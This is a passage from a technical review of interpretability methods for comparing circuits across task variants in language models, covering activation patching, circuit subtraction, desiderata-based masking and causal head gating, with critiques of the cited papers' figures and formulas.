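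Activation patching supports part of this account. Without intervention, the model assigns food words a probability of 0.16 after "The hot dog was". Replacing the whole residual stream at "dog" with its cold-dog value lowers this to 0.00 at layer 2 but only to 0.13 at layer 20. Patching "was" instead has no effect at layer 2 and lowers the probability to 0.00 at layer 20. So the information moves from "dog" to "was". However, these patches replace everything at a position at once, so they can't confirm that this MLP block and head are responsible.

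A high value for "delicious" may mean that the hot-dog prompt promotes the word or that the cold-dog prompt suppresses it, since a difference of 3 could come from 5 and 2 or from 1 and −2. The difference can also include components that barely affect the prediction, such as the one along the temperature direction from the previous section. At layer 20 that component was 15, not much less than the 21 for edibility.

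The absence of a word is also weak evidence. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, food words ranked low at the "dog" in "hot dog", yet a simple classifier trained on the activations for other foods and animals labelled it as food with near certainty. The activations contained the food meaning, but not in a form that the unembedding matrix turns into food words.

Finally, the top words depend on the network. Tuomi compared five Pythia models that differed only in their random starting values, using four other contrasts, such as "tomorrow" versus "yesterday". The average Jaccard index between their lists of top ten words was 0.08. But in all 20 combinations of model and contrast, the difference vector favoured words for the right concept over words for its opposite. Contrastive projection is therefore a decent way to form a hypothesis about what separates two prompts, though individual words are weak evidence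 for it.

### Subtracting one circuit from another

One can also find a circuit for each variant and compare the circuits instead of the activations. If $C_D$ is the circuit for the antonym prompt with ten examples and $C_I$ is the circuit for the prompt with an instruction, the units only in $C_D$ ($C_D \setminus C_I$) are candidates for inferring the rule, and the units in both circuits ($C_D \cap C_I$) are candidates for producing the antonym. An advantage over activation differences is that both circuits come from ablation or patching, so every unit in them has already had some measured effect on the output.

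Early comparisons of this kind looked for overlap. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary with a circuit for questions about the colours of objects. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. This was strong early evidence that models reuse the same heads for different tasks, but it is uncertain how far the finding generalises. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from later work that researchers should not assume either that heads will be reused in a new setting or that they won't. It also notes that its own comparison of two tasks with yes-or-no answers does not establish whether the heads that matter to both tasks weigh the evidence or just produce the "yes" or "no".

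Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied set operations on circuits in a more controlled setting. They trained a small transformer with 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, or shifting its first symbol to the end. They found a circuit of neurons for each operation, setting everything outside the circuit to its average value. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.2 and 0.3. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but did worse than several others on tasks they weren't trained for.

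A test on another task can easily overstate how well a circuit performs that task. The copy circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for faithfulness to the full model on the swapping task, where the correct answer differs from a copy only at the two ends of the string. On the tokens that differ, it scored 0.01 because it was still copying.

The researchers also combined pairs of circuits by taking their union, which keeps every neuron that belongs to either. The results, as accuracy on a task, are hard to predict from the separate circuits:

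| Circuits combined | Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo (copy, then repeat the last symbol) | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Shift and echo | Shift | 95% | 0% | 56% |
| Reverse and echo | Echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

The combined circuits in the first two rows can do something that neither circuit could do well alone, which is impressive. The last two rows are more worrying for anyone who wants to subtract circuits. The union of the reverse and echo circuits contains every neuron of the echo circuit, yet it almost completely fails at echoing. Part of this failure may occur because the neurons outside the union take their average values from the reversing task rather than the echoing task. That can't explain the third row, where the outside neurons keep their averages from the shifting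 task. Accuracy on shifting fell by 39 percentage points only because the echo circuit's neurons were active again.

A neuron's contribution depends on which other neurons are active. Mondorf and colleagues tested unions rather than set differences, but subtraction has the same problem because it assumes that the circuit for a whole task is roughly the sum of the circuits for its parts.

### Skill Path

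Chen, Yang and colleagues developed a more elaborate form of subtraction in *Skill Path* (2026), an earlier version of which was *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (2024). In both papers, they studied GPT-2 small and looked for paths, meaning chains of connected units, that serve a general skill. The skills are using the previous token, induction (predicting "B" after "A" if "A B" occurred earlier), and learning from examples in the prompt.

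An MLP block makes it difficult to isolate a path because it processes the sum of several inputs in a nonlinear way. The method therefore rewrites its output as

$$\text{mlp}(x + a) = \text{mlp}(x) + \text{mlp}(a) + \text{compensation}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream and $a$ is the attention output. The compensation term is whatever makes the equation exact. It contains any effect that arises only when the two inputs occur together, and the method always leaves it in place. A mechanism that depends on such a combination may then be partly invisible.

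The method uses three texts for each sample. The original text requires the skill, the background text keeps most of the content but removes the need for the skill, and the self text contains only the end of the prompt. Here are two of the examples:

| Skill | Original text | Background text | Self text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | chinese lesson 1.2: chinese | chinese lesson 1.2: The | chinese |
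| Learning from examples | Two answered questions, then "The country of citizenship of Théophile Gautier is A:" | The final question alone | A: |

The researchers find a circuit for each text and keep the paths that appear only in the first. The score of a path is

$$\text{Eff}(p) = \frac{\text{samples with } p \text{ in the original circuit but in neither of the others}}{\text{all samples}}$$

Suppose a path is in the original circuit for 90 samples out of 100. In 10 of those 90 it is also in the background circuit, and in another 5 it is also in the self circuit. Its score is 0.75. In the 2024 version, this would meet the cut-off of 0.7 for induction but not the cut-off of 0.8 for learning from examples.

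Using many samples makes the subtraction less sensitive to accidents in any one circuit. The subtraction also seems fairly robust to the choice of background text. When Chen and colleagues wrote the background text for induction in four different ways, the final graphs differed by only 3.5–5.8%. However, the method discards any path that serves both the skill and the background. In the 2024 version, it may also keep paths unrelated to the skill, because the circuit for each text preserves the model's next-token prediction. The model generally predicts different tokens after "chinese lesson 1.2: chinese" and "chinese lesson 1.2: The", so some paths may survive the subtraction because they produce the word "lesson" rather than because they perform induction.

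Sample selection is another concern. At first, no path scored above 0.54 for the previous-token skill or 0.61 for induction. Chen and colleagues reasoned that the model often gets these easy cases right without using the skill, so they split the samples into two clusters by their strongest paths, kept the higher-scoring cluster, and repeated this until the samples no longer split clearly. Their reasoning is plausible, but choosing samples because they contain certain paths inevitably makes those paths look more consistent.

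As a check, the researchers removed the paths for each skill and recorded how often the model still gave its original answer. Removing 500 random paths left 18–30% of the answers intact, while removing the paths for a skill left at most 8%. But removing any skill's paths had this effect on every set of samples, including those for other skills. Removing the paths for counting objects from examples, for instance, changed nearly all the answers on the simplest previous-token samples.

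Chen and colleagues attribute this to complex skills containing simpler ones. When they removed only the induction paths that were absent from the previous-token graph, 88% of the previous-token answers survived, compared with only 42% when they removed a similar number of random paths. Removing the shared paths therefore seems to cause most of the damage. They did not test whether the unshared paths are important for induction itself, and a good sub-circuit would need to pass both tests.

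The overlap figures also point to nested skills. The reported overlap between induction and the previous-token skill was 0.19 with ordinary ACDC circuits and 0.74 after the Skill Path procedure. But either the measure or its description is wrong. The 2024 version defines overlap as the share of paths in the first graph that also appear in the second, and gives 0.81 for one of the example-learning graphs and the previous-token graph. The example-learning graph has 589 paths, so 477 of them would have to be in the previous-token graph, which has only 325. The two versions also describe different procedures for finding the initial circuits but give identical results for both the removal test and these overlaps. For these reasons, it would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers.

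### How a threshold can create a difference

A method that subtracts finished circuits must first decide which units belong to each one. This reduces each unit's score to a yes or no, so a small difference near the cut-off can determine whether a unit is included. For example, a researcher might score three heads by how much ablating them harms each variant of the antonym task, and keep those that score at least 0.05.

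| Head | Score with ten examples | Score with an instruction | Difference | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.002 | Only in the circuit for examples |
| B | 0.300 | 0.060 | 0.240 | In both circuits |
| C | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.043 | In neither circuit |

Subtracting the circuits leaves head A as the only candidate for inferring the rule, although it matters almost equally to both variants. Head B counts as shared, although it matters five times as much with examples. The subtraction also removes head C, even though the difference in its importance between the variants is more than twenty times that of head A.

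The classification of head A is also unstable. If the scores in the table are the true ones, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.005, then repeating the experiment with new prompts would place head A only in the circuit for examples about 34% of the time. It would place the head only in the circuit for instructions about 18% of the time, and in both or neither the rest of the time. A large circuit search produces many heads like this, because most methods find more units with small effects than with large ones.

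Keeping a fixed number of top-scoring units instead of using a fixed cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because there is still a boundary. A head can now drop out of a circuit because another head's score went up.

It is better to subtract the scores first and apply a threshold to the difference, with an error estimate from repeated samples of prompts. In the example, this would put head B first, then head C, and leave out head A. The scores must be on a common scale, though. If the intact model's lead for the right antonym is 4 logits on one variant and 2 on the other, a head that supplies a quarter of the lead in both cases will score 1.0 and 0.5. Dividing each score by the model's total lead on that variant removes this misleading difference, but the result is unreliable when the model barely succeeds on one variant.

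## Swapping activations between variants and specifying the expected outcome

Activation patching between two task variants avoids the main weakness of subtraction because it directly tests whether a unit causes the difference in the model's behaviour. It therefore excludes units whose activations differ without affecting the output.

However, a single swap doesn't show which sub-task a unit serves. Swapping a late unit that holds the finished answer can change the output as much as swapping an earlier unit that infers the rule. To tell these units apart, researchers either trace the connections between the units that matter or specify in advance how the output should respond to several different swaps.

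### Off-by-one addition

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) traced model connections on a task they call off-by-one addition. The ordinary prompt gives correct sums followed by an unfinished one, as in "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=". In the off-by-one prompt, every example answer is one too high ("1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3="), so the model should answer 7 instead of 6. Both prompts require addition, but in the second the model must also infer and apply an extra step. This contrast is much tighter than the one between the two antonym prompts because the layout and final question stay the same. All six models in the study learned the extra step to some degree, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight examples.

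The main analysis uses Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers of 16 heads. Let $F$ be the logit of the ordinary answer minus the logit of the off-by-one answer. The effect of a swap is then

$$r = \frac{F_{\text{swapped}} - F_{\text{off}}}{F_{\text{off}} - F_{\text{ord}}}$$

where $F_{\text{ord}}$ and $F_{\text{off}}$ are the intact model's values on the two prompts, and $F_{\text{swapped}}$ is the value on the off-by-one prompt after the swap. An $r$ of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and −100% means that it fully restored ordinary addition. On average, $F_{\text{ord}}$ was 7.17 and $F_{\text{off}}$ was −1.26. A swap that raised $F$ from −1.26 to 1.02 would have an $r$ of −27%, and the model would go back to preferring 6.

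Ye and colleagues searched backwards from the output using path patching. They reran the off-by-one prompt with one head's output taken from the ordinary prompt, and let the change reach only the output logits. Ten heads had an effect of more than 2%. Four are in the last two layers and mostly attend to the current token. The other six attend from the final "=" to the answers in the examples, which contain the evidence for the extra step. The strongest of the six had an $r$ of −27%.

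To find out what supplies these six heads, the researchers repeated the procedure, but this time let each change reach only the information that one of the six copies from the tokens it attends to. This revealed eight more heads. Further searches found nothing else with a large effect, leaving 18 of the model's 672 heads in three groups:

| Group | Heads | Layers (0 to 41) | Attention | Proposed role |
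|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 29–38 | From each example answer to the "=" before it | Register that the answer is one higher than expected |
| Function-induction heads | 6 | 25–39 | From the final "=" to the example answers | Bring the "+1" to the new sum |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | 40–41 | To the current token and the start of the text | Settle the final output |

This account has some gaps. The previous-token heads start at layer 29, so their outputs can't reach the function-induction head in layer 25. The role of the consolidation heads is also unclear. Adding their outputs to a different prompt had a combined effect that worked against the extra step.

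The evidence for the function-induction heads is much stronger. With 16 examples, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. Replacing the outputs of these six heads with their values from the ordinary prompt reduced this to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Setting the outputs of the six function-induction heads to zero or to their averages also restored ordinary addition completely. This suggests that these heads carry only the extra step, since removing heads that carried the whole answer should also have removed the ordinary sum.

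Another test supports this interpretation. Ye and colleagues took the outputs of the six heads, plus three weaker ones, and added them to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", which the model would normally complete with "3". This promoted "4", and the same shift appeared for other numbers. Heads that only encoded "7" would have promoted "7" every time. Each head supplied a different part of the function. For example, one promoted the next number, another suppressed the original number, and a third promoted all larger digits.

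The full circuit is less convincing, with a faithfulness of 78.4% on a scale where 0% is the intact model doing ordinary addition and 100% is the intact model doing off-by-one addition. This scale suits a sub-circuit because the ability to add does not raise the score. But 78.4% corresponds to an $F$ of 0.56, so on average the circuit still slightly favored the ordinary answer. Adding six heads that the search had missed raised the score to 89%, enough to tip the average toward the off-by-one answer. The search may have missed them partly because it used only four examples, a setting where the model's accuracy was 33%.

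### The same heads in other tasks

Ye and colleagues then tested the six function-induction heads on four other pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task adds a shift to the other: adding two to a sum, giving the letter after the correct one in a multiple-choice test, moving a letter two places along the alphabet (a Caesar cipher), or adding in base 8 instead of base 10. Replacing the six heads' outputs with their values from the unshifted task sharply reduced accuracy on all four shifted tasks, and the model gave the unshifted answer more often.

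Accuracy on the two tasks with letters was still 12% for multiple choice and 36% for the cipher. Ablating the three weaker heads as well reduced both to about 0%. The original search had excluded these three heads because they fell below a 2% cut-off chosen on one task, but they matter more on others.

Base-8 addition shows how limited the shared function is. Some sums have the same answer in base 8 as in base 10, while others need one or both digits corrected. Gemma-2 kept the base-10 answer in 93% of the sums that needed no correction, but it made the right correction in only 14% of those that needed one digit changed and 16% of those that needed two. After Ye and colleagues ablated the six heads, it made no corrections. The heads therefore seem to contribute a rough shift that sometimes gives the right answer, rather than a procedure for base-8 arithmetic. All the tasks in the study involve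 some kind of shift, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism extends to every function.

Reusing heads is different from reusing the signals they carry. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* makes this distinction about its own transfer tests, which take the patched activations from the new task. It also applies to Ye and colleagues' results, where changing the shift from one to two, or to a negative number, changed the outputs of several heads. The tests show that the same heads matter across tasks, but the content they pass on depends on the task.

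In Llama 2 7B, the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the ten strongest heads that Todd and colleagues identified as carrying the task are all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that late heads take over when the rule applies to a result, such as a sum, that the model must compute first. That is plausible, but Llama 2 is a poor model for the comparison because it got only 6% of single-digit off-by-one sums right.

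### Stating what each swap should do

A researcher can build the interpretation of units into the search for them, rather than interpreting them afterwards. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau et al., 2023) introduced a way to do this, usually called desiderata-based masking. Each training item has three parts: an original input, an alternate input, and the output the model should give on the original input after the researcher replaces the right units' activations with those from the alternate input. This target output can be the original answer, the alternate answer or something else. A desideratum is a set of items that express the same requirement.

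The method trains a mask with one number $w$ between 0 and 1 for each unit. During a run on the original input, the unit's activation becomes

$$w \cdot v + (1-w) \cdot v_{\text{alt}}$$

where $v$ is its current activation and $v_{\text{alt}}$ is its activation on the alternate input. If these are 4 and 10, a $w$ of 1 leaves the activation at 4, a $w$ of 0 changes it to 10, and a $w$ of 0.75 gives 5.5. The value of $v$ already reflects any swaps in earlier layers, so training evaluates the units in combination.

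Training adjusts the mask to bring the outputs closer to their targets. It also applies a sparsity penalty, which one can write as

$$\lambda \sum_i \sqrt{1-w_i}$$

where $\lambda$ controls its strength. Swapping one unit completely costs $\lambda$, while half-swapping two units costs about $1.4\lambda$, so the penalty favours a few complete swaps over many partial ones. After training, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1, and the units with a 0 are the selected ones. Davies and colleagues found that rounding usually made little difference, probably because the penalty had already pushed most values to one end or the other.

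They tested the method on LLaMA-13B, using short arithmetic problems with variables. They wanted to find the units that copy the value of $x$ to the final token, where the model can combine it with $y$. The candidates were the 40 heads and one MLP block in each of the model's 40 layers, 1,640 in total.

Suppose the original problem sets $x = 12$ and $y = 30$ and asks for $x + y$, which is 42. In the alternate problem, $x$ is 45, so the answer is 75. The value-change requirement is that swapping the activations of units that copy $x$ should change the output to 75. But swapping the activations of late units that hold the finished sum would do the same, so this requirement can't distinguish those units from the ones that copy $x$.

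The operation-change requirement can distinguish the units that copy $x$ from the units that hold the result. The original problem asks for $x + y$ with $x = 45$ and $y = 30$, and the alternate asks for $x - y$ with the same values. The units that copy $x$ carry 45 in both problems, so swapping them should leave the output at 75. Swapping the units that hold the result would change it to 15. This requirement would be useless by itself, since a mask that swaps nothing satisfies it.

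The results on new problems fit this reasoning. Each mask below selected ten units, and the scores are the percentage of cases in which the first digit of the output matched the target:

| Training requirements | Value change (+, −) | Operation change (+, −) | Value change (×) | Operation change (+, ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Value change only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
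| Both | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

With only the value-change requirement, the mask selected ten MLP blocks, mostly in layers 27 to 36. With both requirements, it selected nine attention heads in layers 11 to 19 and one MLP block in layer 27. Davies and colleagues suggest that the first mask found units that write the computed result, while the second found units that copy the variable. This would explain why the locations differ and why the first mask failed on operation changes.

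The last two columns test multiplication, which was absent from training. The mask trained on both requirements did well on both tests. But the mask trained on value changes alone also scored 82% on problems with a new value, so transfer on that test doesn't show that a mask has found the copying step. The difference between 13% and 91% in the last column is much stronger evidence.

The experiment used only 90 training examples and 90 test examples. The researchers also chose the strength of the sparsity penalty using scores on held-out problems, which may have slightly inflated the reported scores. Still, this could hardly explain the gap of 71 percentage points between the two masks on operation changes.

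### Object, label or position

The same method can help interpret a circuit that researchers have already found. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how LLaMA-7B tracks which object is in which box. They had used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in four groups, but this didn't show what information each group carries. A head could carry the object itself, the label of the box in the question, or the object's position in the list.

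Each possibility predicts a different answer after a swap. In a shortened version of the original prompt, Box X holds a document, Box Y a pot and Box Z a cross. The prompt ends with "Box X contains the", so the model should answer "document". The alternate prompts put a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and differ only in their questions:

| Information the heads may carry | Question in the alternate prompt | Expected answer after the swap | Reason |
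|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B contains the | cup | The cup is the alternate answer |
| Label | Box Y contains the | pot | The original prompt puts the pot in Box Y |
| Position | Box C contains the | cross | Box C comes third, and the cross is third in the original prompt |

For each group of heads, Prakash and colleagues trained a separate mask for each requirement. In the group that acts directly on the output, the object mask kept all 40 heads. In two earlier groups, the position masks kept 5 of 7 heads and 14 of 20. The model therefore seems to find the object's position in the list and then retrieve the object from that position. The same heads had the same roles in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

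It is surprising that position mattered more than the label, since the question identifies the box by its label. However, a weakness of the label test is that its alternate prompt asks about a box that isn't in the prompt's own list, so the prompt has no correct answer and the model may process it unusually.

"Position" is also a vague description. Prakash and colleagues tried 11 variations of the alternate prompt to find out what kind of position the heads carry, and the expected answer appeared only 16–38% of the time, compared with 14% for choosing one of the seven objects at random. The rate was 35% when they added unrelated text at the start, 25% when they added another box and object at the start, and 18% when they changed "is in" to "is not in". They speculate that the model counts the statements about boxes and also tracks their meaning, but they say this needs more work.

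### Predicting a third answer

The label and position tests have the advantage that the expected answer differs from the correct answers to both prompts. A swap that does nothing or simply copies the alternate answer can't produce it.

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) uses this design on Llama-70B. In one prompt, the model must find the fruit in a list. In another, it must find the vehicle in a different list that also contains a fruit. If some heads carry the criterion "is a fruit", moving their signal into the second prompt should make the model choose the fruit from the second list. The researchers swapped only the heads' queries, the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to. Swapping one head at a time was often too weak because other heads counteracted the change, so they trained a mask over all heads together.

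The selected heads produced the expected item 86% of the time for types of object, 84% for people's professions, 50% for nationalities, and only 4% for rhyming words. They also did poorly when the question came before the list, where the model seems to evaluate each item as it processes the list and store the result with that item, relying less on a criterion carried by the final token. A mask can therefore identify a real mechanism but miss another that the model uses for the same sub-task.

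Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, made the expected outcomes more systematic by first writing down an algorithm that the model might use. In their stories, two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains. They hypothesized that the model first identifies the answer as the second drink, then uses this to fetch the word "coffee".

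In the alternate story, Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea. If the researchers swap the residual stream at the final token after the model has fetched the answer, the output should change to "tea". If they swap it earlier, the signal should only indicate the first drink, so the output should change to "beer", the first drink in the original story. Llama-3-70B-Instruct consistently switched to "beer" when they swapped the residual stream at a layer between 34 and 52. After layer 56, it switched to "tea" in all 80 test cases. This is good evidence for two separate steps, although each story has only two drinks. Stories with three or more would test more strictly whether the early signal represents the order.

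### Selecting directions instead of heads

The residual stream carries many kinds of information at once, so replacing all of it can show when the model has some information but not which part of the vector holds it. In the belief-tracking study, Prakash and colleagues therefore trained masks over directions in the residual stream. They collected activations from 500 examples and used singular value decomposition to describe them in terms of perpendicular directions. Each mask has one number per direction, and here a 1 means the direction is swapped in.

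If $V_m$ is the matrix whose columns are the selected directions, then $W = V_m V_m^\top$ extracts the part of a vector that lies along them. The new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = W h_{\text{alt}} + (I - W) h_{\text{orig}}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In a two-dimensional example, let $h_{\text{orig}} = (3, 1)$ and $h_{\text{alt}} = (5, 8)$. Selecting only the second direction gives $(3, 8)$, which keeps the first value from the original run and takes the second from the alternate run.

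Masks over directions are more precise than masks over heads, but they can also overfit the training examples more easily. Prakash and colleagues trained each mask on 80 examples and tested it on another 80 of the same form. Swapping the whole vector, which involves no training, gave the same two results in the same layers, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the switch from beer to tea. The selected directions might still not work for very different stories.

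*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) trains masks that select a fixed number of heads. The swaps are all-or-nothing throughout training, so the masks don't need to be rounded at the end. The study also tests whether swapping the selected heads can trigger a response as well as suppress it. In all three models, swapping 3–4% of the heads did both.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for units that a model uses to recall one fact in one type of question. Zeroing the units had to remove the answer, patching their activations into a prompt with the subject hidden had to restore it, and neither intervention could affect other facts or other types of question. For questions about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the selected units reduced performance on the target question by 29–89%, compared with at most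 8% elsewhere. Patching recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the country's name.

These results show that some units are specific to one fact and one type of question. They are weaker evidence that the model has no shared store of facts, because the training objective penalises selecting units that help with every type of question. The mask would therefore tend to leave such units out even if there were many.

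### The need for a hypothesis

The main drawback of specifying outcomes is that the researcher must already have a hypothesis about the sub-task's variables. Davies and colleagues had to assume that the model copies the value of $x$ before doing the arithmetic. In the box experiment, Prakash and colleagues had to think of testing position. If they had tested only objects and labels, they would have missed the main role of two groups of heads. None of their three requirements explained the remaining group of five, so they had to name it after its attention pattern.

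A mask that passes its tests can also fit several hypotheses. The value-change mask in LLaMA-13B seemed to work very well until Davies and colleagues changed the operation. Adding requirements rules out more alternatives, but only those the researcher has thought of. Researchers can specify less in advance with path patching, since Ye and colleagues could search for any head that affected the choice between 6 and 7. They still needed hypotheses to interpret those heads and design later tests.

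A suitable hypothesis for the antonym task is that the model represents the rule separately from the word. The original prompt could give ten antonym pairs and end with "fast", while the alternate gives ten English–French pairs and ends with "house". Swapping the units that carry the rule should produce "rapide", the French for "fast". Swapping the units that carry the finished answer should produce "maison", the French for "house". A second requirement could use an alternate prompt that keeps the antonym rule and changes only the word, so that swapping the rule units should have no effect.

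This design would help separate the rule from the answer, but it wouldn't isolate units that infer the rule only from examples. The natural comparison for that is between the demonstration prompt and the instruction prompt for the antonym of the same word. Both prompts have the same correct answer, so a successful swap of the inferred rule would leave the output unchanged, and so would a swap of irrelevant units. Comparing these variants requires a different kind of target, such as a mask that makes the model fail on one variant but still succeed on the other.

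## Training one mask to keep one variant and break the other

Nam and colleagues introduce contrastive causal head gating, which trains a mask under which the model should still perform the retained variant but fail the forgotten one. The method extends causal head gating, which handles one task at a time.

### One gate per attention head

Causal head gating multiplies each attention head's output by a gate $G$ between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. The masks in the previous section swapped in activations from another prompt, but setting a gate to 0 replaces the head's output with zeros, so the usual objection to zero ablation applies.

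Training adjusts only the gates, one per head, and keeps the model's weights frozen, so it takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. It makes the correct continuation $y$ of each prompt $x$ as probable as possible by minimizing the loss $-\log P(y \mid x)$, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The method needs no corrupted prompts, and the answer can be many tokens long, so Nam and colleagues could apply it to worked solutions to mathematics problems.

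This loss can't show by itself which heads matter. A gate may end up near 1 because the head helps, or because the head does nothing and training had no reason to move its gate. Nam and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(G; D, \lambda) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x; G) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $\ell$ and $h$ index the layers and heads, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse sigmoid, which maps values between 0 and 1 to the real numbers. It maps a gate of 0.5 to 0, 0.98 to about 4, and 0.02 to about −4. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1, and a negative $\lambda$ towards 0. The push is weak, and Nam and colleagues clip it at the extremes so that the first term dominates.

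They fit the gates three times. The first fit has no penalty. The second and third both start from its result, one with pressure towards 1 (giving the mask $G^+$) and one with pressure towards 0 (giving $G^-$). Because of the shared start, differences between $G^+$ and $G^-$ should come from the penalty. A head that helps stays open even under pressure to close, a head that does harm stays closed even under pressure to open, and a head that does neither follows the pressure. Three hypothetical heads show how this turns into scores:

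| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation: $G^-$ | Interference: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevance: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Interfering | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Irrelevant | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The paper's text gives a different formula for irrelevance, $G^-(1-G^+)$, but this must be a mistake, because it would give the irrelevant head in the last row a score of 0.0004.

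Nam and colleagues checked these roles in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using problems in syntax, common sense and mathematics. They applied $G^+$, ranked the heads by each score, and ablated them in that order. The probability of the correct text fell as they ablated facilitating heads, hardly changed as they ablated irrelevant ones, and rose as they ablated interfering ones until there were none left. This is a fair test of whether the scores predict the effects of ablation, but only in a model that already has the mask applied. The same head might behave differently in the intact model, where all the other heads are fully open.

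### Different runs find different heads

Nam and colleagues repeated each fit ten times with different random seeds. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering (a score of at least 0.5) in at least one run, but few had the same role in every run. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in at least one run | Facilitating in all ten | Interfering in at least one run | Interfering in all ten |
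|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 68–73% | 0.7–1.5% | 51–59% | 0–0.2% |
| Common sense | 57–75% | 3–19% | 22–56% | 0–0.6% |
| Mathematics | 74–81% | 18–38% | 14–47% | 0.1–1.3% |

For syntax, the share of heads that facilitate at least once and the share that interfere at least once add up to more than 100% in every model. At least 19% of heads must therefore have had both roles, nearly always in different runs.

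Redundancy could explain much of this. If two heads can do the same job, the pressure to close gates can lead one run to keep only the first and another to keep only the second. Each head then looks facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in others, although neither has changed. A head can also help in combination with some heads and interfere in combination with others, which would explain the switches between facilitating and interfering. Nam and colleagues similarly conclude that the models contain many overlapping circuits that are each sufficient, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

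The runs still agree more than they would by chance. In an average run on syntax, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating. If each run had picked a random quarter, about 94% of heads would have been facilitating at least once, and only about one in a million in all ten runs. So there seems to be a small stable core, and it is larger for mathematics.

This variation also affects Nam and colleagues' comparison of their method with activation patching. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they took each head's highest facilitation score over ten or more runs, and found that the heads patching had identified scored significantly higher than the rest. This difference is good evidence that the two methods partly agree, but we can learn little about an individual head from a high maximum because so many heads have one.

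### The contrastive objective

With $D_R$ as the prompts to retain and $D_F$ as the prompts to forget, the contrastive version subtracts one loss from the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(G; D_R, \lambda) - \mathcal{L}(G; D_F, \lambda)$$

Minimising this makes the right answer likely on the retained variant and unlikely on the forgotten one. For the antonym task, $D_R$ could contain the instruction prompts and $D_F$ the prompts with ten examples. Swapping the two datasets trains a mask to keep the ten-example variant and break the instruction variant.

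Training one mask has an advantage over subtracting finished circuits because the same mask has to meet both requirements at once. Redundant heads are also less of a problem for the forgotten variant, because breaking it requires turning off all of them or blocking their signal later in the model.

Nam and colleagues specify that $\lambda$ is negative, which should favour closed gates. In the printed equation, however, the penalty has no effect. It depends only on the gates, so it is identical in both losses. Writing $\text{NLL}_R$ and $\text{NLL}_F$ for the parts that depend on the prompts,

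$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \left(\text{NLL}_R - \lambda \sum \sigma^{-1}(G)\right) - \left(\text{NLL}_F - \lambda \sum \sigma^{-1}(G)\right) = \text{NLL}_R - \text{NLL}_F$$

This brings back the problem the penalty was meant to solve. If a head matters to neither variant, training leaves its gate roughly where it started, so a closed gate is weak evidence that the forgotten variant needs the head, and an open gate is weak evidence that the retained variant does.

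The experiments may have used a different form from the printed one, but the documentation of the released code doesn't show whether they did. PyPI's *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, the download page for the paper's software package, describes the three fits for a single task but no contrastive objective. Its table also swaps two of the paper's definitions, labelling a head that follows the pressure in both directions as interfering and one that stays closed in both cases as irrelevant. The paper's definitions make more sense.

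Adding a single penalty outside the subtraction would easily repair the equation, but its sign would affect what the mask shows. If the penalty pushes gates towards 0, the gates that stay open mark heads that the retained variant needs, but the closed gates include both heads specific to the forgotten variant and heads that do nothing. If it pushes gates towards 1, only the gates on heads whose removal helps the objective should stay closed, and these heads are the better candidates for inferring the rule from examples. Fitting both masks, as in the original method, would separate the two groups.

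### A model with two heads

There is a further problem with the subtraction, which Nam and colleagues don't discuss and which no penalty of this kind would solve. A hypothetical model with two important heads illustrates it. One head reads the examples and matters only to the forgotten variant. The other produces the antonym and matters to both. The losses are invented for illustration:

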